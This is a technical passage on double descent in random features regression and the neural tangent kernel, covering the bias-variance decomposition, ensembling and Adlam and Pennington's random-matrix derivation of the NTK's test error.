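Progress at finite width has come from weakening the assumptions about the data. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette, 2023) derives an error formula for given training and test sets, without assuming that the inputs come from a sphere or that the labels follow a particular model, and reports that it accurately predicts errors on real data. But the formula is for ridge regression with λ > 0. Hu and colleagues also require λ > 0, and in 2024 they still left the exchange of limits to future work. The ridgeless formula for finite-width random features therefore rests on a proved limit for positive λ, a plausible conjecture and accurate simulations.

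The order of limits does matter when we take λ to zero and make the activation linear. If the activation is exactly linear from the start and d is smaller than both n and N, the features have rank d. Atanasov and colleagues find that the ridgeless excess error is then σ²(d/n)/(1 − d/n), whatever the features are, so there is no peak at N = n. If we start with a nonlinear activation, set λ to zero and then let the activation become linear, the error for d < N < n is σ²N/(n − N), which diverges at N = n. However weak the nonlinear part is, an unpenalised fit can use it to fit noise with all N coefficients. The two answers agree if we first let N/n go to infinity. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) takes the corresponding limits in its formulas and recovers the linear regression results of Hastie and colleagues and of Wu and Xu.

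### Two peaks in the sample size

The test error of linear regression on the raw inputs peaks at n = d, and that of random features regression peaks at n = N. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, showed that both peaks can appear in a single model when the sample size n grows with N and d fixed. They call the peak at n = d the linear peak and the one at n = N the nonlinear peak.

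The test error has two peaks because the features take the form of a linear part plus noise. When N > d, the linear part of the feature matrix reaches its maximum rank, d, at n = d. Alone, it would have eigenvalues near zero there, as in ordinary linear regression, but the nonlinear part raises them and keeps the full matrix well conditioned. The full matrix becomes badly conditioned only at n = N, where the nonlinear part also reaches its full rank. The peak at n = d is therefore finite and smooth, while the peak at n = N diverges when there is no penalty.

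The ridgeless formula reproduces both peaks, at n = d and n = N. Take a tanh activation, N = 10d, r² = 1 and σ² = 5, which is an SNR of 0.2. The excess error is 4.0 at n = d/2, rises to 7.6 at n = d, falls to 4.4 at n = 3d and diverges at n = 10d. Without label noise, the error falls from 0.54 at n = d/2 to 0.16 at n = d and 0.017 at n = 3d, so the peak at n = d comes only from fitting label noise. The error still diverges at n = N because the random hidden weights also contribute to that peak.

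A stronger nonlinearity flattens the peak at n = d. With a ReLU in place of tanh in the noisy example, the error is 2.2 at n = d/2, 3.1 at n = d and 3.8 at n = 3d, so it keeps rising towards the divergence. d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated four activations at d = 100, N = 10d and the same SNR, with a penalty of 10⁻³. As the activation became more nonlinear, from linear through tanh and ReLU to the absolute value, the peak at n = d weakened and the one at n = N grew. The nonlinear part regularises the fit at n = d but also allows the network to fit noise with all N units.

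They found the same two peaks, one at n = d and one where n was comparable to the number of parameters, in neural networks with every layer trained. The student was a tanh network with three layers of weights, and an untrained ReLU network with 100 units per layer supplied the labels, again at an SNR of 0.2. The inputs had 196 dimensions, and training ran for 1,000 full-batch gradient steps. The peak at n = d also appeared earlier in training. On structured data such as CIFAR10 images, they reported several linear peaks at sample sizes below d, because groups of input directions have different variances.

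Adlam and Pennington's triple descent is a different phenomenon that appears as the width grows with the data fixed. It arises because the two parts of the NTK have very different numbers of features. Both of its peaks are nonlinear in the terminology of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that averaging several networks or adding a penalty suppresses the peak at n = N but hardly affects the one at n = d. For averaging, the formula supports this. Each network with N > n is the infinite-width predictor plus an error that depends on its own random weights, and averaging ten networks divides the mean square of that error by ten. The infinite-width predictor keeps its peak at n = d.

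Their conclusion about the penalty is too broad for random features, because they only compared λ = 10⁻⁵ with λ = 10⁻³. Both are negligible next to the 0.09 that a ReLU's nonlinearity adds to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. At n = d and an SNR of 0.2, the best penalty for the infinite-width ReLU kernel is about 1.16, and with r² = 1 it lowers the excess error from 2.48 to 0.85. So a penalty can also remove the linear peak, but it has to be much larger than the one needed to control the divergence at n = N.

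## Which randomness causes the peak

In the random features model, the bias as Mei and Montanari define it diverges at N = n even when the labels contain no noise. They hold the inputs and the hidden weights fixed and average only over the label noise, so any error that varies with the inputs or the weights counts as bias. Authors who average over more sources of randomness reach different conclusions about the cause of the peak.

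In linear regression with isotropic inputs and φ = 2, the choice of convention changes the squared bias by a factor of two. Each fit misses half of the signal, so averaging over the noise alone gives a squared bias of r²/2. Fits to different data sets miss different halves, so averaging over data sets as well gives a mean fit of β/2 and a squared bias of r²/4. The other r²/4 becomes variance, which leaves the test error unchanged. For general φ, averaging over the noise alone gives a squared bias of r²(1 − 1/φ). Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, derive r²(1 − 1/φ)² for averaging over data sets as well.

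Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, argue that the bias should not diverge, because it is meant to measure the model's wrong assumptions, which should matter less as the network gets wider. They therefore average over every source of randomness. In this section only, P denotes the network's random parameters (here the hidden weights), not their number. X denotes the training inputs, ε the label noise, and D both X and ε.

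### The law of total variance gives two answers

Once the variance has several sources, we need a way to separate them. The usual tool is the law of total variance, which for a prediction ŷ at a new input reads

Var ŷ = Var E[ŷ | D] + E Var[ŷ | D]

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, call the first term the variance due to sampling, which is the variance that remains after averaging infinitely many networks trained on the same data, and the second the variance due to optimisation. To estimate both, they trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks at each width, using ten random seeds for each of the two averages. On CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the variance due to sampling rose slowly with width and levelled off. The variance due to optimisation fell once the networks were overparameterised.

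This seems to make initialisation responsible for the peak, but we could equally well have conditioned on P first. Suppose that P and D are independent coin flips with values ±1 and that the prediction is

ŷ = P + 2D + 3PD

The total variance of ŷ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Conditioning on D gives Var E[ŷ | D] = 4, which leaves 10 for the parameters. Conditioning on P gives Var E[ŷ | P] = 1, which leaves 13 for the data. The two splits differ because the product term 3PD depends on both coins, and its variance of 9 is assigned to whichever source we did not condition on.

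### A symmetric split

Adlam and Pennington give the product its own term. For any set S of the random sources, they require that

Var E[ŷ | sources in S] = sum of V_s over all nonempty subsets s of S

This subset-sum rule fixes every term. Single sources come first: V_P = Var E[ŷ | P], and likewise for V_X and V_ε. Pairs follow by subtraction, for example

V_PX = Var E[ŷ | P, X] − V_P − V_X

and V_PXε is whatever remains of the total variance. (Some of their written-out formulas for V_Pε and V_PXε condition on X and ε where they should condition on P and ε, so the rule is the safer definition.) In the coin example, V_P = 1, V_D = 4 and V_PD = 9.

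No term can be negative. If P′ and D′ are independent copies of P and D, then V_PD is a quarter of the mean square of

ŷ(P, D) + ŷ(P′, D′) − ŷ(P′, D) − ŷ(P, D′)

This combination is zero when the effects of parameters and data simply add up, so V_PD measures how far they are from doing so.

Statisticians call this split the analysis of variance, or ANOVA. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently applied it to a linear two-layer network whose fixed first layer is a random orthogonal projection. In their example, with a small ridge penalty, the interaction between inputs and initialisation is the largest part of the variance at the interpolation threshold. They also compared sequential splits, and found that removing label noise, then inputs, then initialisation makes the inputs look dominant, but swapping the last two steps makes initialisation look dominant.

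### The terms for random features

Adlam and Pennington computed all the terms for random features regression with Gaussian inputs and a linear target, in the proportional limit. Let K be the n × n kernel matrix K_N(X, X) + λI. Two traces determine everything:

τ₁ = Tr K⁻¹/n, τ₂ = Tr(XXᵀK⁻¹)/(nd)

Their limits solve the pair of equations

ζτ₁τ₂(1 − λτ₁) = (φ/ψ)(ζτ₁τ₂ + φ(τ₂ − τ₁)) = φ(τ₁ − τ₂)((η − ζ)τ₁ + ζτ₂)

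With r² = 1 and primes for derivatives with respect to λ, the bias B and the variance terms are

- B = τ₂²/τ₁²
- V_P = τ₂′/τ₁′ − B
- V_X = φB(τ₁ − τ₂)² / (τ₁² − φ(τ₁ − τ₂)²)
- V_PX = −τ₂′/τ₁² − B − V_P − V_X
- V_Xε = σ²V_X/B
- V_PXε = −σ²(τ₁′/τ₁² + 1) − V_Xε
- V_ε = V_Pε = 0

The two zeros mean that label noise matters only through the training inputs it is paired with. For an odd activation such as tanh, changing the sign of every training input reverses the effect of the noise on the prediction, so the effect cancels when we average over inputs.

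In the ridgeless case, τ₂/τ₁ equals the constant a from the earlier error formula, so the bias is a²r². It falls as N grows towards n and stays constant once N exceeds n. Adlam and Pennington prove that the bias never rises with width and that only V_PX and V_PXε diverge at N = n. The table applies their theorem to the earlier ReLU example, with n = 3d, r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

| N/n | B | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xε | V_PXε | Excess error |
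|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.03 | infinite | 0.32 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| ∞ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.46 |

At N = 2n, the share of the variance attributed to initialisation is 83% when conditioning on the data first and 13% when conditioning on the parameters first. The table also reproduces the pattern that Neal and colleagues measured. Their variance due to sampling is V_X + V_Xε here, which rises from 0.28 at N = n/2 to 0.36 at N = n and then stays there. They trained both layers of their networks on real images, so the agreement is only qualitative.

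Neither source of randomness is enough to cause the peak by itself. If we fix the hidden weights, take N < n and average the fit over many data sets, we get the best predictor these N features allow, because least squares is unbiased. Its error ar² is finite. If we instead fix the data, take N > n and average over hidden weights, we get the infinite-width predictor, which also has a finite error. The error diverges only when we use a single set of weights with a single data set and their feature matrix has singular values close to zero.

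Adlam and Pennington illustrate the theorem with a ridgeless tanh model at φ = 1/16 and an SNR of 100. The error diverges even with so little label noise, because V_PX diverges and does not depend on the noise. More noise makes the peak larger by increasing V_PXε.

Linear regression on the raw inputs has no random parameters, so its peak at n = d must come from V_Xε. The random features model also has this peak, and averaging over initialisations does not remove it because V_Xε stays the same.

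### Averaging over networks and data sets

The split predicts what averaging can achieve. Draw k_P sets of hidden weights and k_D independent data sets, train a network on every combination, and average all k_P k_D predictions. In the coin example, the average is P̄ + 2D̄ + 3P̄D̄, where bars denote means, and its variance is 1/k_P + 4/k_D + 9/(k_P k_D). The general formula has the same form:

excess error = B + V_P/k_P + (V_X + V_Xε)/k_D + (V_PX + V_PXε)/(k_P k_D)

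Either kind of averaging therefore shrinks the terms that cause the peak. In Adlam and Pennington's simulations with d = 8,192, n = 16,384, a tanh activation, an SNR of 5 and a penalty of 10⁻⁶, the peak fell as either k_P or k_D increased, as predicted. Without a penalty, the limiting error at N = n stays infinite for any finite number of networks.

For a fixed number of trained networks, k_P k_D, the interaction terms are the same however we divide the effort. Minimising the rest gives

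best k_D/k_P = (V_X + V_Xε)/V_P

In the ReLU example, this ratio is 0.26 at N = n/2, 1.3 at N = 2n and 7.4 at N = 10n, so narrow networks gain more from new initialisations, while wide networks gain more from new data.

Adlam and Pennington call averaging over data sets bagging, but their data sets are independent. Bagging in practice resamples a single data set, and the overlap between the samples weakens the effect. Someone with two independent data sets could also pool them, but for ridgeless fits this can be worse than averaging. At N = 2n in the example, averaging two fits that share their hidden weights lowers the error from 2.19 to 1.28. Pooling the data doubles the sample size to N, where the error diverges unless the fit has a ridge penalty.

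d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, compared averaging over initialisations with using a wider network. Above the threshold, the ridgeless formula favours width. An average of k networks of width N exceeds the infinite-width error by (ar² + σ²)n/(k(N − n)), while one network of width kN exceeds it by only (ar² + σ²)n/(kN − n). Below the threshold, averaging can win, because extra width may move the network onto the peak. At N = 0.6n in the ReLU example, averaging two networks lowers the error from 4.70 to 2.66, but doubling the width raises it to 9.08. d'Ascoli and colleagues found such a region too. They also point out that several small matrix inversions cost less than one large one, and that an infinite ensemble with almost no penalty did better than a single network with the best penalty.

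To test this in deeper networks, they trained five-layer networks on ten principal components of CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. They scaled the output so that the weights stayed close to their starting values. When they averaged 20 of these networks, the error was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the theory predicts. With a smaller scale, which lets the weights move further, the error of the average dipped near the threshold and rose again at larger widths. So the random features account begins to fail even when the features can change only moderately.

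### Competing accounts of the peak

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that label noise and initialisation cause the peak. They remove the sources in a fixed order: first the variance due to noise, then that due to initialisation, then that due to the inputs. In the symmetric notation, their noise variance is V_Xε + V_PXε, their initialisation variance is V_P + V_PX, and their sampling variance is V_X. The first two diverge.

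Adlam and Pennington reply that the names "noise variance" and "initialisation variance" are misleading, because averaging over initialisations removes the divergence of the first and averaging over data sets removes that of the second. The ensembling formula of d'Ascoli and colleagues supports this, since it divides the noise variance into a part that ensembling does not change and a part that shrinks as 1/k_P. The two papers give the same total bias and variance and differ only in how they attribute the variance to its sources.

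Rocks and Mehta raise a more basic objection. They argue that averaging over the hidden weights gives the bias of an ensemble rather than of the one network that was trained, and that this is why the bias appears to stop falling at N = n. They keep the weights fixed and average only over data sets, which makes their bias B + V_P. In the ReLU example, this falls from 1.55 at N = n/2 to 0.72 at N = n, 0.37 at N = 2n and 0.15 at N = 10n. It is the better measure of what a single network can express. The symmetric split gives both B and V_P, so it can be used with either definition of bias.

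Recent accounts mostly treat the variance as a whole. *From Approximation to Emergence* says double descent is "largely about the variance term". This is true if the variance includes randomness in the inputs, but not under Mei and Montanari's convention, where the peak without label noise is entirely bias. Nikolaou replaces the variance with "expressed information", the entropy of the prediction at a new input when the training sample and any random seed are redrawn. Double descent appears as a peak in this quantity. In one classification task with noisy labels, a single decision tree had 0.66 bits of expressed information and an excess error rate of 0.131. A random forest, which averages many randomised trees, had 0.045 bits and an excess error rate of 0.005, although both fitted the training labels almost perfectly. Because expressed information combines the effects of the sample and the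 seed, it can't be used to attribute the peak to their interaction.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) bound the excess test loss of a classifier by a sum of terms, one of which is the loss added by using a single trained model instead of a Bayesian average over models. They tested this on five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, where the best possible loss is log 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659. An approximate Bayesian average, from eight chains of noisy gradient descent with a Gaussian prior on the weights, had a loss of 2.303.

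This fits the prediction that averaging over parameters alone can remove the peak. But the prior and the added noise also regularise each chain, so averaging may not fully explain the result. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinarily trained networks on random labels, the loss still rose towards the peak. They also kept the data fixed, so we can't tell from their experiment whether averaging over data sets would have worked as well.

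For the NTK, the choice between the two kinds of averaging matters more. Adlam and Pennington also computed the split for a centred tanh network with both layers in the kernel, again at φ = 1/16 and an SNR of 100. At N = n, this model is far past its interpolation threshold and no term diverges, but V_P, V_PX and V_PXε all peak slightly below that width. Averaging over data sets can't remove the bump because V_P itself peaks in this model, but averaging over initialisations shrinks all three terms.

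## How Adlam and Pennington compute the NTK's test error

Adlam and Pennington derive the test error of the full NTK, which includes the first-layer weights, in the proportional limit. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. Since their wide teacher network is equivalent to a linear target plus noise, we can take yᵢ = ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ + εᵢ, where β has a random direction, r² = ‖β‖² = 1 and the noise has variance σ². The student is the same two-layer network as before,

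f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩/√d)

At initialisation, the entries of the wᵢ are standard Gaussian and the output weights aᵢ are Gaussian with variance v. The activation σ has mean zero under Gaussian input. The predictor is ridge regression with the student's NTK and penalty λ. Unless noted below, centring removes the student's initial output f₀.

### Two kernels and two thresholds

The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ is aᵢσ′(zᵢ)x/√(dN), where zᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, x⟩/√d. Taking inner products of these derivatives at two inputs x and x′ gives the first-layer kernel K₁:

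K₁(x, x′) = (⟨x, x′⟩/d) · (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² σ′(zᵢ)σ′(zᵢ′)

The rest of the NTK is the second-layer kernel K₂, which comes from the output weights and is the random features kernel. The variance v scales K₁, so only K₂ remains as v goes to zero. On the training inputs, K₁ is the entrywise product of two random matrices, XXᵀ/d and a matrix of averaged slopes. Random matrix theory has few tools for entrywise products, although it has good ones for ordinary matrix products.

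The ranks of the two kernels suggest where the test error might peak. K₁ comes from dN features per input, so its n × n matrix has rank at most dN, while K₂ has rank at most N. With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, K₁ can reach full rank with ten hidden units (10,010 parameters), but K₂ needs 10,000 hidden units (about ten million parameters).

In general, K₁ can fill the sample space once P is about n, and K₂ can fill it once P is about nd, which is of order n² when d is proportional to n. The ranges around these two sizes are the linear and quadratic transitions. Adlam and Pennington call the range between them "abundant parameterization" and the range above both "superabundant".

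At the linear transition, the whole kernel first becomes able to fit arbitrary labels. K₁ reaches full rank well before the quadratic transition, so an exact fit is already easy there, and only K₂ would be singular on its own. We can't tell from rank alone whether the error rises there, or by how much. That requires the full calculation, which assumes N is proportional to n and so covers only the quadratic transition.

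### The first-layer kernel becomes linear

Consider two different training inputs with ρ = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, which is of order 1/√d. Averaged over the weights, the slope factor in K₁ is v(ζ + ζ₂ρ + …), where ζ₂ is the squared mean of zσ′(z) for a standard Gaussian z. The corresponding entry of K₁ is therefore

vζρ + vζ₂ρ² + a random fluctuation

The slope factor is an average over N hidden units, so it fluctuates by about 1/√N. Multiplying by ρ reduces the fluctuation to about 1/√(dN), which is of order 1/n. For a ReLU network with n = d = N = 1,000 and v = 1, the typical sizes of the three terms are 0.008, 0.00016 and 0.0008.

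The fluctuations are too small to matter. The squares of all n² of them add up to a number of order 1, which is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the matrix they form. At most a bounded number of its n eigenvalues can therefore stay above any fixed size. The ρ² term behaves as it did in the infinite-width random features kernel, contributing a single eigenvalue of about vζ₂n/d in the all-ones direction. On the diagonal, ρ is close to 1 and the entry is close to vη′. Since vζXXᵀ/d accounts for only vζ of this, we are left with

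K₁(X, X) ≈ v(η′ − ζ)I + vζXXᵀ/d

A new input has a small ρ with every training input, so K₁(x, X) ≈ vζxᵀXᵀ/d, with no counterpart to the identity term.

Adlam and Pennington prove this approximation by writing its error as a sum of independent random matrices, one per hidden unit, and applying the matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds the largest eigenvalue of such a sum. Apart from the single all-ones term, the difference between the two sides has a largest eigenvalue of at most about d^(−1/4), with high probability. This bound shrinks slowly and is still about 0.1 at d = 10,000. The slow rate comes from a crude estimate of one remainder, and every other term in the proof is of order d^(−1/2), up to small powers of d.

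The right-hand side does not contain the hidden weights. When N is proportional to n, the first-layer kernel has already reached its infinite-width limit, because it averages over dN features rather than N. Any effect of width on the test error must therefore come from K₂.

The identity term acts as a built-in ridge of v(η′ − ζ), which is positive for every nonlinear activation. For ReLU with v = 1, this ridge is 0.25, while the nonlinearity of K₂ adds 0.091 at infinite width. The ridge also keeps every eigenvalue of the full kernel away from zero, so the ridgeless test error can't diverge at N = n as it does for random features.

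For K₂, Adlam and Pennington use Gaussian equivalence and replace the N × n feature matrix by F = √(ζ/d)WXᵀ + √(η − ζ)Θ. The full kernel, with the explicit penalty included, becomes

K = (λ + v(η′ − ζ))I + vζXXᵀ/d + FᵀF/N

The only random matrices in this expression are X, W and Θ, and all three are independent and Gaussian.

### The error as a sum of traces

The training error is the easier of the two errors. The fitted values are y − λK⁻¹y, so the residuals are λK⁻¹y. Averaging yyᵀ over the direction of β and over the noise gives XXᵀ/d + σ²I, and hence

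E_train = (λ²/n) Tr[(XXᵀ/d + σ²I)K⁻²]

Define τ₁ = Tr K⁻¹/n and τ₂ = Tr(XXᵀK⁻¹)/(nd), as for random features but with the new K. The derivative of K⁻¹ with respect to λ is −K⁻². Writing primes on τ₁ and τ₂ for derivatives with respect to λ, we get

E_train = −λ²(τ₂′ + σ²τ₁′)

Let k be the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. The prediction at x is kᵀK⁻¹y. Expanding the squared error gives the test error as the variance of the target, minus twice the average of ⟨β, x⟩kᵀK⁻¹y, plus the average of (kᵀK⁻¹y)². The middle term contains one inverse of K and the last contains two.

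We can average over x, β and the noise directly, because none of them appears inside K⁻¹. This leaves traces such as Tr(WXᵀK⁻¹XWᵀ)/(d²N). Here X and W appear both inside and outside the inverse, so the eigenvalues of K alone don't determine the trace.

### Linear pencils

K contains products of up to four random matrices, such as XWᵀWXᵀ. The standard theorems for Gaussian block matrices require each block to be linear in a random matrix. We can meet this requirement by introducing a variable for each intermediate step of the multiplication, which gives a larger matrix with simpler blocks.

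Suppose we want the inverse of λI + XXᵀ/d. Solving (λI + XXᵀ/d)a = u is the same as introducing b = Xᵀa/√d and solving

λa + Xb/√d = u

−Xᵀa/√d + b = 0

The inverse we want is therefore the top-left block of the inverse of a larger matrix, whose block rows are (λI, X/√d) and (−Xᵀ/√d, I). Because each block of the larger matrix contains X at most once, this representation is called a linear pencil.

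For the full kernel, Adlam and Pennington use four blocks. In terms of Ka = u, the extra unknowns are b = Xᵀa, c = Fa and e = Wᵀc. Each row below lists the coefficients of one equation:

| a | b | c | e | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (λ + v(η′ − ζ))I | vζX/d | √(η − ζ)Θᵀ/N | √(ζ/d)X/N | u |
| −Xᵀ | I | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −√(η − ζ)Θ | −√(ζ/d)W | I | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −Wᵀ | I | 0 |

To check this, start from the second row, which gives b = Xᵀa. The third row then gives c = √(η − ζ)Θa + √(ζ/d)WXᵀa, which is Fa, and the fourth gives e = WᵀFa. In the first row, the terms with c and e add up to

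(1/N)(√(η − ζ)Θᵀ + √(ζ/d)XWᵀ)Fa = FᵀFa/N

The first row is therefore Ka = u, and the top-left block of the pencil's inverse is K⁻¹. (In the main text of the paper, the block with Θᵀ has a factor 1/d where it needs 1/N. The supplement has the correct factor.)

Other blocks of the inverse contain products of K⁻¹ with X, W and F, so pencils can also represent expressions in which these matrices multiply K⁻¹. By a general theorem of noncommutative algebra, every rational expression in matrices has a pencil, though not a unique one. For the two terms of the centred test error that contain K⁻¹ twice, Adlam and Pennington use pencils with eight and nine blocks.

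### Operator-valued free probability

Free probability treats large independent random matrices as random variables that don't commute, and uses the normalised trace as the expected value. A single trace is not enough for a pencil, because its blocks have different sizes and meanings and the same X appears in several of them. Operator-valued free probability records the trace of each square block separately. The "expected value" of a matrix with four rows and columns of blocks is then a 4 × 4 matrix of numbers, which is what "operator-valued" refers to.

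Write the pencil as Q = Z + R, where Z holds the constant blocks and R the random ones, and let G be the small matrix of block traces of Q⁻¹. In the limit, G solves

ZG = I + S(G)G

where S(G) is the average of RGR, with each number in G standing for a multiple of the identity. The equation follows from Gaussian integration by parts: for a standard Gaussian g, the mean of g·h(g) equals the mean of h′(g). If we apply this to every random entry in the identity (Z + R)Q⁻¹ = I, the average of RQ⁻¹ becomes minus the average of R̃Q⁻¹R̃Q⁻¹, where R̃ is an independent copy of R. In high dimensions, the block traces can replace the Q⁻¹ between the two copies of R̃.

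The two-block pencil shows how this works. Let g₁ and g₂ be the normalised traces of the top-left and bottom-right blocks of Q⁻¹. The average of X(g₂I)Xᵀ/d is g₂ times the identity, and the average of Xᵀ(g₁I)X/d is (n/d)g₁ times the identity. The equation for G therefore reduces to

g₁ = 1/(λ + g₂)

g₂ = 1/(1 + g₁/φ)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the Marchenko–Pastur equation for XXᵀ/d instead of XᵀX/n. For λ = 0 and φ = 2, the solution is g₁ = 2. This agrees with the exact finite-size average d/(d − n − 1) from isotropic regression.

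The four-block pencil works the same way but produces more equations. Adlam and Pennington first double its size to make it symmetric, then obtain ten polynomial equations in six unknowns, including τ₁ and τ₂. The largest pencil, which they need only without centring, gives more than thirty equations in twenty unknowns. In every case the unknowns reduce to τ₁, τ₂ and their derivatives, although the paper doesn't show the elimination.

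The system for the four-block pencil becomes much easier to read if we keep one extra unknown s and write g = τ₂/τ₁:

1/τ₁ = λ + v(η′ − ζ + ζg) + s(η − ζ + ζg)

g = 1/(1 + ζ(v + s)τ₁/φ)

s = 1/(1 + (n/N)(η − ζ + ζg)τ₁)

These are the equations for an infinitely wide network whose second-layer kernel has been multiplied by a factor s between 0 and 1. The factor approaches 1 when N is much larger than n and 0 when N is much smaller, leaving only K₁. The ratio g is the share of the signal that the average prediction misses.

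For ridgeless random features, where v = 0, the equations give s = 1 − n/N when N exceeds n. So s falls to zero as N decreases to n, where τ₁ and the test error diverge. With v > 0 and a nonlinear activation, 1/τ₁ is always at least v(η′ − ζ), so τ₁ stays bounded and s never reaches zero.

### The main theorem

Eliminating s gives the two coupled equations for τ₁ and τ₂ that Adlam and Pennington state, here slightly rearranged:

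φ(ζτ₁τ₂ + φ(τ₂ − τ₁)) = ζτ₁τ₂[ψ(1 − λτ₁) − v(φ + ψ(η′ − ζ)τ₁ + ψζτ₂)]

ζτ₁τ₂[1 − λτ₁ − v(η′ − η)τ₁] = φ(τ₁ − τ₂)((η − ζ)τ₁ + ζτ₂)

Setting v = 0 recovers the pair for random features. The equations have several solutions, and the relevant one is determined by its behaviour when λ is complex. For λ > 0 it has positive τ₁ and τ₂. The theorem then gives both errors, with centring:

E_train = −λ²(σ²τ₁′ + τ₂′)

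E_test = E_train/(λτ₁)² − σ²

The formula subtracts σ² because the test labels contain no noise, so E_test is the excess test error. The factor λτ₁ equals 1 minus the average diagonal entry of the matrix that turns labels into fitted values. The first term of E_test is therefore the generalised cross-validation estimate, which is exact for the NTK in this limit.

This simple relation emerges only at the end of the calculation. The target's own variance contributes 1 to the test error, and the term with a single inverse contributes 2(g − 1). The terms with two inverses contribute 1 − 2g − τ₂′/τ₁² from the signal and −σ²(1 + τ₁′/τ₁²) from the noise. When we add these up, everything involving g cancels. (The paper's printed sum reverses the signs of τ₁′ and τ₂′ at this point, but its final formula is correct.)

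Without centring, the network fits y − f₀(X) instead of y. Averaged over the output weights, f₀(X)f₀(X)ᵀ is v times the second-layer kernel matrix, which equals K minus its other two terms. The training error therefore gains

vλ²[τ₁ + (λ + v(η′ − ζ))τ₁′ + vζτ₂′]

and dividing by (λτ₁)² again converts it into test error.

One example is the centred ReLU network from the random features section, with n = 3d, N = 2n, an SNR of 5 and v = 1. In the ridgeless limit, solving the three equations for τ₁, g and s by repeated substitution gives τ₁ = 2.28, τ₂ = 0.55 and s = 0.85 after a few rounds. Scaled back to r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the NTK's excess error is 0.69, compared with 2.19 for random features of the same width. At N = n, where the random features error diverges, the NTK's error is 0.77. Without centring, the NTK's error at N = 2n is about 0.10 higher.

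### How much of the derivation is proved

Adlam and Pennington give an explicit bound for the reduction of K₁, and the final step uses established theorems about Gaussian block matrices. The replacement of the nonlinear features in K₂ is less secure. They give the main intuition and refer to earlier work for the details. They say that they don't check whether the correlations within K meet the known sufficient conditions, only that these correlations are weak. The earlier proofs also cover only the random features kernel, whereas here XXᵀ appears beside it as a separate term.

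The ridgeless limit causes less trouble than it did for random features of finite width, because the built-in ridge keeps all the eigenvalues above roughly v(η′ − ζ), whatever the sample size.

Fan and Wang (2020) provide independent support in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved the limiting eigenvalue distribution of the NTK for networks with any fixed number L of hidden layers, each with a width proportional to n. In parallel with Adlam and Pennington, they used the same idea to remove the entrywise products. Their result covers non-Gaussian inputs, roughly as long as the inputs have nearly equal lengths and normalised inner products smaller than n^(−1/4). The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

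Let C₀ = XXᵀ/d, let C_ℓ be the kernel matrix of the features in hidden layer ℓ, and scale the activation so that η = 1. The eigenvalues of C_ℓ follow from those of C_{ℓ−1} in two steps. First multiply them by ζ and add 1 − ζ, which is the linear-plus-noise rule. Then apply the Marchenko–Pastur equation with the ratio of n to the layer's width, which accounts for the finite number of units. Fan and Wang show that the NTK has the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as

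rI + C_L + ζC_{L−1} + ζ²C_{L−2} + … + ζᴸC₀

where r is the sum of η′ᵏ − ζᵏ over k from 1 to L. With one hidden layer, this is Adlam and Pennington's kernel with v = 1. The fixed-point equation that Fan and Wang derive for that case also agrees with the equation for s, so for smooth activations their proof confirms the limit of τ₁.

Depth strengthens the built-in ridge. For tanh, rI accounts for 11% of the kernel's average eigenvalue with one hidden layer and 46% with five.

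Fan and Wang tested the prediction on networks with five hidden layers. With 3,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions and 6,000 units per layer, the observed eigenvalues closely matched the limit. They also matched it for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but only after Fan and Wang removed the ten directions of largest variance. On unmodified images, the prediction matched the last layer's kernel but not the NTK. This makes sense because strong common patterns make the inner products between images large, and the reduction of the first-layer kernel requires them to be small. The theorem covers only eigenvalues, so there is no corresponding formula for the test error of a deep network.

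### Other scales and other methods

At the linear transition, where n is of order dN, the reduction of K₁ no longer holds. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, worked out the eigenvalues there, on a problem that Pennington suggested to them. (Their "quadratic scaling" means that n grows like d². In terms of parameters, this is the linear transition, with P of order n.)

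On this scale the two kernels switch roles. K₂ has a rank of only about √n, too low to affect the limiting eigenvalue distribution. K₁ becomes the matrix of inner products between n vectors with dN entries each, and its eigenvalues spread out like those of a sample covariance matrix. Each entry is the product of an input coordinate and a hidden unit's slope. Both factors depend on the same input, so the entries are correlated, and the eigenvalue distribution is more complicated than the Marchenko–Pastur law.

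Benigni and Paquette also say that K₁ is a multiple of the identity in the proportional limit. This is true only when ζ = 0, because otherwise the linear term vζXXᵀ/d remains. They do not compute the test error, so the NTK's error at the linear transition still lacks a formula like the one Adlam and Pennington found for the quadratic transition.

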